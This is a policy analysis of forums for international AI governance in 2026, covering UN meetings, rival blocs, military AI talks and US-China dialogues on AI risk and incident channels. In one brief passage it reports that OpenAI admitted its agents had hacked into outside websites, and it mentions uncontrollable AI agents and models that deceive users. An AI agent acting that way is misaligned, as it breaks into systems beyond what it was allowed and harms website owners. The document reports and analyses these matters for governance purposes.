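It has discussed AI every year since 2023. On 23 September 2026, France convened a meeting at which the heads of three AI companies spoke. One European diplomat told Reuters that the aim was to draw attention to the practical risks of AI losing control (The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards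 for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious safety incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. The day before, an OpenAI executive had said that Altman would also ask governments to adopt benchmarks for AI systems' capabilities and the quality of companies' safeguards.

Kratsios rejected a global regulator. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he told the Council, as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted global bodies to share good practice instead. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for emergency response and cooperation across borders. Amodei's list had little chance of becoming a resolution because the United States opposed global rules and held a veto. Yet his request for incident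 reporting partly succeeded elsewhere within days, when Washington and Beijing agreed on their own channel for AI incidents, which the United States would have blocked as a global rule.

Poorer countries had a different complaint, about access to technology and who writes the standards for it. At a Council debate on 24 November, Pakistan's ambassador repeated his country's September warning about the denial of technology, according to the Turkish-language report *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*. He also demanded that nobody ever use AI systems to target nuclear command and communications, a demand that should appeal to any nuclear power (Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026)). At the September meeting, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to developing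 countries becoming "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", governed by standards they had little part in writing (The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*).

These objections matter to any government that wants the Council to act, because a binding rule has to work in countries such as Pakistan and Congo, whose officials would have to write the laws and inspect the companies. A sponsor could reduce the opposition by using the same resolution to offer help with those tasks.

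### Rival clubs

China has set up its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. The Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) confirms the number of countries and the headquarters, and gives the aim as AI that develops in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction". It describes principles and aims, but no duties such as testing models or reporting accidents.

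The organisation shows how fast a chosen group of countries can move when one of them leads. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed it a year earlier. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system, although the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. In a speech the next day, Guterres called it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. At the conference that followed, President Xi promised 5,000 AI training places over five years, an offer aimed at the governments that had just put capacity-building first in Geneva.

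Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion, held a week after the signing, in which speakers said the organisation was more about optics than clear commitments. They may prove right about the commitments. They also said that few African countries had joined, but Arab 48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) counts ten, about a third of the members.

The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Participants in the same discussion worried that the two groups would encourage countries to see AI governance as a choice between the United States and China. Kazakhstan has not made that choice, since it joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Shanghai agreement in July.

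Neither club includes both of the countries with the most advanced AI, so neither is a suitable place to settle a risk that those two countries create together. Each could still help its members with tasks such as checking DNA orders, which don't need the other side's consent. The G20's membership is better suited to extreme risk, because this group of large economies includes the United States and China as well as India and Brazil. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. It is still unclear whether that means extreme risk or economic growth, and British officials will presumably face the same pressures as the summit hosts.

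### Military AI

Because the Global Dialogue excludes military AI, governments discuss it in other places. Two of them make a useful comparison.

The first is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in The Hague in February 2023. They cover every military use of AI, from logistics to nuclear command. Each government decides for itself whether to endorse the final text, so the organisers don't need a unanimous vote. About 60 governments endorsed the text in The Hague, including the United States and China. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number, not including China, endorsed a more detailed text that called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. At the third summit, in A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed, and neither the United States nor China was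 among them. The Dutch defence minister compared the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government would accept limits but fears being the only one to keep them.

The other forum is a UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human approving each strike. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* describes the 2021 review conference, which sent the subject back to the experts because of resistance from Russia, the United States and others.

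The next review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Before it met, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be binding (Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026)). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some delegations would not even accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

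Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports two views of the mandate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and pointed out that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both views are defensible. After more than ten years of talks, the parties, including the United States and Russia, have agreed to draft a text. But the states that objected to a binding text in 2021 can object again in 2028, and the weapons are already in use.

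Supporters of a ban could instead seek a treaty without the objectors. The Red Cross notes that 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee in October 2026, and those states could write one themselves. When the same convention failed to ban anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, a group of governments did this and opened their treaty for signature in 1997. Most of the world joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because they feared Russia, which was free to use mines. A treaty written only by willing states can be quick and strict, but it is weakest where a member faces an armed neighbour that has not joined.

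REAIM didn't require consensus, so it could move quickly and cover a wide agenda, but it still lost the two most important signatures. The experts' group kept the United States and Russia involved by settling for very little. The major powers didn't want to bind themselves in either forum. An official who faces that problem should work on what those governments expect of each other before trying a new forum.

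### Matching the forum to the goal

A sensible way to choose is to start from the result and work back to the guest list.

The official should first list the states that would have to change their behavior for the risk to fall. If there are only two, a meeting of 193 will cause delay. The official should then ask whether the agreement would still work if one state refused to join. A warning line between Washington and Beijing works without other countries, but a ban on dangerous experiments fails if one country with good laboratories stays out and welcomes the researchers. The official should also consider how much the delegates need to reveal, since they won't describe a weakness in their own power grid with 160 delegations listening. Finally, the people who will carry out the agreement should have a say in writing it.

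The answers usually suggest a forum:

| Goal | Where to start | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Warn a rival of an AI accident | The two governments | Each side learns of accidents from the press |
| Compare ways of testing models | A group of countries with AI institutes | Members send diplomats and no testers |
| Get leaders' attention for a neglected risk | A summit or the G20 | The host drops the risk from the next agenda |
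| Learn what most countries want, and offer help | The UN Global Dialogue | Ministers from the main AI powers stop coming |
| Make every state outlaw help to terrorists | The Security Council | A permanent member rejects the idea of any rule |
| Limit a weapon that major powers want | Talks that include those powers | The mandate is renewed with weaker verbs |
| Set a strict standard despite those powers | A treaty among willing states | Members with armed rivals start to leave |

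Many goals need more than one forum, and the order matters. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much on AI unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). That suggests the two countries should first settle a narrow arrangement and then offer it to others. If they agreed on which AI incidents deserve a warning, for instance, the G20 could adopt the same definition, and the UN could help countries without an AI institute apply it. The drawback is that the later countries would receive a finished text, which was Wagner's objection. The two governments could partly address this by leaving some parts open, such as who receives a warning when an incident affects a third country.

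The clearest early warning that a forum may fail is a change in who attends. When a government sends its treasury secretary to one set of talks and an adviser to another on the same subject, it has shown which it takes seriously. A change in wording from one meeting to the next can be another warning, as when "develop" replaced "negotiate". A forum that adds child safety, energy and jobs to a discussion of engineered pandemics may have lost its original subject to more popular ones. A long list of signatories proves little if the text allows each of them to carry on as before.

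Governments rarely leave a forum they helped create, because leaving looks like a defeat. It is easier to set a test for the forum at the start. An official who proposes two years of consensus talks could ask the minister to agree in writing, before the talks begin, on what they should produce in the first year and where the work will go if they don't.

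## Choosing topics that rivals can discuss

When rival governments set an agenda, each has topics it wants to raise and others it refuses to discuss. The topics that neither side rules out must still be useful enough to justify the meeting. An easy way to start is to read what each government has already published for its own citizens, because delegates can safely repeat what their regulators have written.

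*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for AI topics that the two countries could discuss. The researchers collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, including regulations, technical standards and company papers, and marked each passage that described an AI risk or a way to govern it. They then rated the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak. The documents overlapped strongly in their concern about unreliable systems and in the idea of using AI to improve safety. They overlapped moderately on the subjects closest to extreme risk, such as dangerous capabilities and model testing.

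A moderate rating can hide a difference big enough to waste a first meeting. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model helps someone build a chemical or biological weapon, compared with what they could do using the internet. A Chinese state-linked think tank tested whether a model produced forbidden content, and listed hazardous chemicals alongside gambling and pornography. Two delegations could agree to "test for chemical risks" and then run quite different tests. The comparison is also dated, because it relied heavily on the Biden order, which Trump has since rescinded. An official should repeat it with current documents.

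### Four questions for each topic

A list of shared concerns is usually too long for an agenda. An official can shorten it by asking four questions about each topic:

- Would both sides suffer the harm?
- Would the exchange reveal little that the other side could exploit?
- Could each side check the results?
- Would the work survive a quarrel about something else?

A government has good reason to keep discussing a harm that would reach its own people. Goldsmith argues in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that open-source AI models for biology pose this kind of danger, because a terrorist anywhere could use one and the resulting disease could spread to any country. Mass persuasion by AI is a weaker topic for now, because American developers list it as a danger but Siddiqui and colleagues found limited recognition of it in Chinese documents.

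Some safety knowledge is easy to share with rivals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, cites an example from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries benefited from preventing accidents on either side, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

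Promises that nobody can check tend to fail. In ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* (2026), Kimmel, a former US diplomat, gives the example of a 2015 agreement in which Washington and Beijing promised not to steal trade secrets online "with the intent" of helping their own companies. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement was short-lived. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with checking much better by letting members fly over each other's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution, so each government knew what inspectors could and couldn't see.

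Quarrels over other subjects have ended many talks. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on the two countries' crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Cooperation lasts longer when each side would lose something by stopping. American and Russian crews kept sharing the International Space Station after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, partly because neither country could easily run it alone.

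Few topics pass all four questions when first proposed, but an official can often narrow one until it does. "Cyberattacks that use AI" is a poor topic because both governments would have to discuss their own methods of attack. "How to warn the maintainers of open-source software about flaws that AI has found" is much better because both countries run that software.

### What could leak

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of doing joint research on AI safety with a rival. The research might make AI systems more capable everywhere. This happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to improve both its safety and its performance. Joint research might also help a rival catch up with the leader, or expose secrets about something other than AI, such as weak points in a power grid. Finally, the rival might use the contact to do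 damage, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

They then judged how far each risk applies to four areas of research. Verification covers ways to confirm claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and definitions, including a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means shared computers and software. Evaluations are methods for testing what a model can do and how safe it is.

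| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Exposed secrets | Chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

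Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are better topics for rivals to discuss than infrastructure and evaluations. They rate no risk above moderate, however, and say governments need not avoid the two riskier areas. Protocols are the safest topic in their assessment because delegates would mostly write down what everybody already knows. That probably also limits how much the delegates would learn from each other.

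The ratings are the researchers' own judgements. They cover only risks, so an official can't use them to decide whether a safe topic is worth discussing. The unofficial talks also partly influenced the choice of areas. The paper cites a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety as one source of the interest in verification. Two of the paper's authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises that series, and a third, Yoshua Bengio, helped to found the series.

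### What negotiators expect to work

Kimmel asked experts to rate 12 discussion topics from 1 to 5, once for value and once for feasibility. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six worked on unofficial dialogues or AI safety. The topics with the highest combined ratings were AI models that help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; dangers from non-state actors such as terrorists; and nuclear risk.

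Both groups thought cooperation on these issues was valuable, but the former officials were much less hopeful about it. They gave only two topics a better-than-even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic on nearly every topic. Thirteen people, most of them Kimmel's own contacts, are too few to settle the matter, and the former officials were all American. Their doubts still deserve some weight because they have watched talks of this kind fail.

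An official who runs a similar poll should choose carefully between adding and multiplying the scores. If they add them, a topic with 5 for value and 1 for feasibility ties with one that has 3 for both. If they multiply them, the first topic gets 5 and the second gets 9. Multiplying makes more sense for a government that can hold only a few meetings, because discussing a valuable topic achieves nothing if the rivals cannot make progress on it.

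The panel put weapons threats near the top, while Bucknall and colleagues put evaluations, the usual way to measure those threats, among the riskier areas. Both could be right, because biological misuse is important and the two governments have similar reasons to fear it, while most of the danger of leaks comes from the detailed content of the tests. Delegates could therefore begin with a protocol for what to test for and how to handle the results, without sharing the test questions.

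### Keeping other disputes out

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend a short list of technical subjects: cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and failures of AI systems that could cripple critical infrastructure. They would exclude export controls, Chinese access to the strongest American models, and any pressure on China to stop releasing open-source models. China would see that pressure as a way to hold back its industry.

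They also oppose bargaining. In their "parallel" version, a term borrowed from the China scholar Matt Sheehan, each government explains how it assesses and reduces a risk, and each adopts whatever it finds useful. Their example is the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They say each government already wanted that policy and that the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it.

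Parallel action can work only where each country gains from a safeguard even if the other does nothing, so it can't produce restraint that either would accept only if its rival did the same. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants agreements on reciprocal limits, with some on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. His goal looks distant for now. Kyle Chan, another Brookings scholar, says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". McGuire favours tougher export controls, but he also wants to keep them out of the safety talks, so an official can defend that separation to hawks as well as to supporters of dialogue.

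Keeping safety talks away from forbidden topics is harder in practice. The officials who run the US–China dialogue also run the trade talks, and some safety questions directly raise a forbidden topic. MacCarthy and Schonander's earlier article, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-source model, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. US delegates can hardly discuss biological misuse without mentioning such results. They could, however, ask how to build safeguards that still work after users modify a model, an unsolved problem, without asking China to stop releasing models.

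### Three topics put to the test

The four questions give different answers for three topics that researchers often suggest.

| | Tests for biological misuse | Research on model internals | Methods for checking compute use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared harm** | Yes | Yes, but indirect | Only if the countries agree on limits to check |
| **Little to exploit** | Yes for procedures, no for test questions | Yes for open models, less so for the newest closed ones | Yes for most methods, less so for inspections |
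| **Checkable results** | Partly | Yes, if researchers use open models | Yes, because each side can try to break a prototype |
| **Survives a quarrel** | Probably, unless the quarrel is about an outbreak | Probably, through universities | Doubtful, because of the dispute over chips |
| **Where to start** | Official working group | Scientists | Unofficial talks |

Tests for biological misuse are the strongest candidate for official talks because such misuse would clearly harm all sides. The main difficulty is secrecy. Testers need expert knowledge of pathogens to write hard questions, and a weapons programme could learn from those questions. Testers also use special instructions to get a model's best performance, and these can help a developer improve its products. One such instruction is "think step by step", which some developers have now built into their models.

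American testers can also check Chinese results more easily than Chinese testers can check American ones. Nearly all Chinese models are open-source, so American testers can download one and see whether the results hold up. Chinese testers can't do this with closed American models, and US delegates should expect them to ask for access. Both sides could instead run their own tests on the same open model and compare the scores. Each would learn how strict the other's methods are, and neither would have to hand over its test questions or a model.

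Researchers who study model internals try to explain how a model reaches its answers by examining the calculations inside it. If they succeed, they might discover that a model is deceiving its users, which would help any country that relies on AI. Siddiqui and colleagues found moderate overlap on this topic too. American documents express more hope that the research will help with oversight, while Chinese ones emphasize how hard AI systems are to understand. Bucknall and colleagues didn't rate the topic, but their general warning applies, since understanding a model better could help a developer make it more capable. Studies of open models probably reveal the least to a rival, because both countries already have the models and anyone can repeat the experiments.

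Scientists can do this work without ministers. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Governments could help mainly by giving scientists clear rules on what they may share and visas to attend each other's conferences.

Methods for checking compute use would let one country confirm how much computing power another has used to train a model. A limit on training would be hard to trust without them, but no such limit exists, so the immediate benefit to either side is small. Research on the methods should reveal little, and some proposed devices would work without details of the chips they monitor. A visit to a data centre is more sensitive, because an inspector could learn about its hardware and security. A rival that helps design a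 checking device could also hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find faults.

The topic's biggest weakness is its close connection to the dispute over chips. Kimmel describes a proposal called Plan A, under which countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He thinks China may see this kind of deal as a hidden attempt to contain it. Some Chinese scholars are nevertheless interested in the underlying science. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong calls for researchers in China, the United States and elsewhere to develop independent checks that don't expose trade secrets or model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). This interest makes the topic suitable for unofficial talks now, so that tested methods exist if governments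 ever want a limit.

### Trying topics out unofficially

Unofficial dialogues can test a topic before an official puts it on an agenda. Concordia AI, an organisation based in China and Singapore, counted 12 such dialogues on AI safety between China and the West, according to Kimmel.

One useful trial concerned biology. In November 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association brought together American and Chinese experts in Beijing. The meeting's joint statement makes seven requests of the international community. One is for rules against mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, and it adds that "such organisms should never be created". Another is for mandatory screening of DNA orders and the customers who place them, but only if "aligned with respective domestic laws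 and practices". Screening costs companies money and requires governments to inspect them, whereas a ban on something nobody has made costs little, so officials comparing the two clauses could expect quicker agreement on mirror life.

Another group began with military AI and added biology later. INHR, an American organisation with a Geneva branch, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, run talks among retired generals, diplomats and other experts from the United States, China and about ten other countries. Their biology working group, formed in May 2024, produced INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which reached a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention that December. Its 20 recommendations include naming one office in each country as the official contact on AI and biology, testing models with harmless stand-ins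 for dangerous experiments, and considering when to restrict the most capable open-source models.

Fourteen organisations endorsed the text, including a centre at Tianjin University, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Johns Hopkins University's health security centre and St Petersburg State University. CNAS experts helped draft it, but CNAS itself did not endorse it because it never endorses documents. The list is good evidence that people in rival countries can accept the same wording, even on open-source models, which MacCarthy and Schonander consider a delicate subject between governments.

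The International Dialogues on AI Safety have met five times since October 2023, and their topics have become easier for governments to discuss. The first statement, quoted by Wasil and Durgin, asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes the second meeting, held in Beijing in partnership with a Chinese research institute. The third, in Venice, produced the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which called for emergency planning and research on independent verification. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the scientists also suggested that countries could refuse market access to developers who don't meet global standards, a proposal few trade ministries would want to discuss with a rival.

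Rival countries can discuss criminals or terrorists who threaten them both more easily than limits on their own companies. The London meeting in 2026 concentrated on cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports the scientists' warning that within a year people with minimal technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could manage. Kimmel's panel favoured similar subjects.

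With so many dialogues, organisers sometimes repeat each other's work. Founders Pledge's *The National Academies’ Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks* reports that several have invited the same leading Chinese AI experts to discuss similar subjects, while other important topics got no attention. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable donations, paid to set up the conclave to address this. The conclave is meant to bring together organisers of unofficial US talks with China, Russia and India, their funders, and officials from bodies such as the State Department and the National Security Council twice a year in Washington. The organisers would report what they had learned, within each dialogue's privacy rules. An official who wanted to try out a topic could use a meeting to find a dialogue that already has the right experts.

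### Whether unofficial talks change official positions

There is little public evidence that unofficial talks change what governments do. The most direct claim is from MacCarthy and Schonander, who write that talks on AI and national security between Brookings and Tsinghua University, held since 2019, helped lay the groundwork for the official US–China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. This is plausible, since both covered similar topics, but they don't cite a document or a delegate to support it. Founders Pledge, which has funded several of the dialogues, calls many of them "highly effective" without giving an evaluation.

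Access to officials is easier to show than influence over them. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that the city's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, met the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton and other experts on 24 July 2025. The *Special Edition* of a newsletter on AI safety in China, which covers the conference that followed, reports that Hinton also discussed safety in private meetings, and that leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed a statement calling for red lines. The meeting with Chen gave the experts an opportunity to persuade a powerful official. In the published account, Chen called AI a strategic priority for Shanghai's development, but he might have said this without the meeting, so it doesn't show that they influenced him.

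The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that the scientists influenced the two governments. The Venice scientists asked for incident reporting in 2024. Two years later, the plans that Bessent described before the Shenzhen summit included a direct channel for serious incidents, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). But OpenAI had meanwhile admitted that its agents had hacked into outside websites, which gave both governments a reason to want a channel regardless of the scientists. The scientists' influence is also uncertain on the issue of terrorists and other non-state actors. Bessent was already talking about keeping AI models away from them in May 2026, shortly before news of the London declaration appeared. In April, Anthropic had announced that its Claude Mythos model could find unknown flaws in software, which could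 have alarmed both officials and scientists.

Better evidence would be an early draft of an official text with wording taken from an unofficial document, or a delegate's account of changing their position after a dialogue. Organisers could also ask officials to write down their views before a series of talks and again a year later. Even a private record would help a funder decide whether to pay for another round.

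The harshest critics object to the official talks that these dialogues are meant to encourage. As Kimmel summarises their argument, China has reasons to concede very little, and long negotiations delay any change to a status quo it often prefers. The critics add that China has been slow to enforce its earlier promises on trade and cybersecurity. Both governments may also want to look responsible while doing nothing. They may use the same words for different things, so that "secure and controllable" AI could mean AI that protects its users or AI that is free of foreign technology. Unofficial statements are especially prone to this ambiguity because the people who write them never have to apply them.

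Kimmel accepts much of this, but he doesn't think it rules out cooperation on dangers that threaten both countries. He advises starting with low-stakes exchanges of information and asking for more as each one succeeds. In his own poll, though, former negotiators were far less hopeful than the people who work on unofficial talks. He concludes that AI safety experts need to present their ideas better to policymakers worn down by years of failed talks. An organiser of unofficial talks could begin by inviting two or three of those negotiators to choose the topics.

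## Talks between rivals: the United States and China on AI

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. By the end of November 2026, the two countries had produced a leaders' statement on nuclear weapons, a dialogue that each side calls by a different name, a plan for an incident channel, and an unwritten understanding about military AI. None of these is legally binding. The record is still useful to anyone planning similar talks, because the two governments have tried talks led first by diplomats and then by finance and trade officials.

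### Diplomats in charge: Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to the Geneva talks when they met in California in November 2023. The talks took place on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese one. Each side explained how it managed the risks of AI.

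The governments then published separate accounts. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. Each government wrote partly for its own public, which would want to know that its delegates had complained.

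Neither account gave a date for another session. In August 2024 the two governments discussed holding one at an appropriate time, but they had not held it when Biden left office in January 2025.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they got further than their delegates had. They affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The statement is clear because it covers one recognisable act. It leaves out earlier steps, such as how far officers may rely on an AI system's warning of an attack when advising a president. It also gives neither country a way to inspect the other's command system.

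### Trade officials take over

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that this summit led to the Board of Trade, a joint body on tariffs and farm goods, and that the May and September summits together led to an agreement to improve communication about AI risks. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attended both summits, according to The Straits Times. His presence suggests that it would be hard to keep chips out of any conversation about AI.

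The present dialogue came out of talks that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng began in New York on 20 September 2026. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that the two teams discussed a communication channel for AI concerns while preparing for that week's summit. The agenda also included tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), these talks were the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations.

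China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultations. The foreign ministry had handled the earlier Geneva meeting, which it called the first session of an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. It was still using that name on 28 September, when its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was ready to continue exchanges through the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). He may have been using a familiar phrase, or his ministry may want to keep responsibility for the subject.

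The dispute over which talks counted as the first extended to the press. Yeni Şafak described the talks planned for November as the first, although both governments described them as the next. An official who reads that a dialogue is the "first" should check which ministry's count that reflects.

Neither side published much about what the delegates said in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". The Straits Times' *China, US discuss tariffs, farm trade ahead of Xi-Trump meeting* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry used the same three adjectives in November for a video meeting about tariffs and farm goods, so readers can learn almost nothing about the AI talks from them. Bessent gave more detail, saying that future sessions could cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody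 can control and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state actors.

### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), at 11:29 that night, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) followed about six hours later. China's commerce ministry published more detail on 28 September, which Global Times reported. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) and Berkowitz both quote the White House text.

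| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the technology** | "Super Intelligence (SI)", which it says both leaders agreed to use | "AI", with no mention of an agreed name |
| **Purpose of the dialogue** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next meeting** | An "exchange" by November | A "round" in November (Xinhua); a dialogue "before the end of November" (commerce ministry) |
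| **Incident channel** | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| **Leaders of the dialogue** | Not named in the quoted lines | He Lifeng and Bessent (commerce ministry) |

The difference over the name began with a post by Trump after the talks, quoted in Mint, in which he said that Xi "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence". The fact sheet presented this impression as an agreement between the two leaders. China's foreign ministry said that all parties could hold discussions and "seek consensus", which implies that they had not yet reached one.

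Using both "AI" and "SI" does no harm for now, because American officials use "SI" for the whole technology, including ordinary AI chips. A later administration might use it more narrowly, since researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A future official could then argue that a channel for "SI incidents" doesn't cover a power cut caused by a much weaker system. A sentence stating that the two terms mean the same thing would prevent that argument.

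The dates matter more. Read strictly, "by November" means before the month starts, but a looser reading allows any day up to the 30th. *США и Китай договорились создать канал связи по инцидентам с ИИ*, from the Belarusian state news agency BelTA, follows the looser reading and translates the phrase as "no later than November". A meeting on 28 October would have fitted the White House and commerce ministry versions but not Xinhua's. Both Chinese versions would have allowed a meeting on 20 November, as would the American one if read loosely. "Exchange" is also vaguer than "round", since a phone call between two deputies is an exchange of views.

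Trump set limits on the dialogue the next day. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He thought the country led China by at least a year, and he said of the technology, "I'm not looking to open it up". Before the summit he had claimed that China, like him, wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. Xi's public remarks that week instead emphasized both countries' responsibility to keep AI under human control.

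These remarks left room for warnings about accidents and general advice about testing, but probably not for Chinese access to an American model. On 10 November Bessent described aims that fit within those limits. He wanted to compare ways to test models and to exchange good practice on keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The second aim became the subject of the Shenzhen understanding nine days later.

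### The chip rule

Between Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Earlier rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to those companies but were less clear about whether a data centre in Malaysia, for example, could buy the chips legally and then rent them to those companies. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the new rule on 15 November and filed it the next day. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

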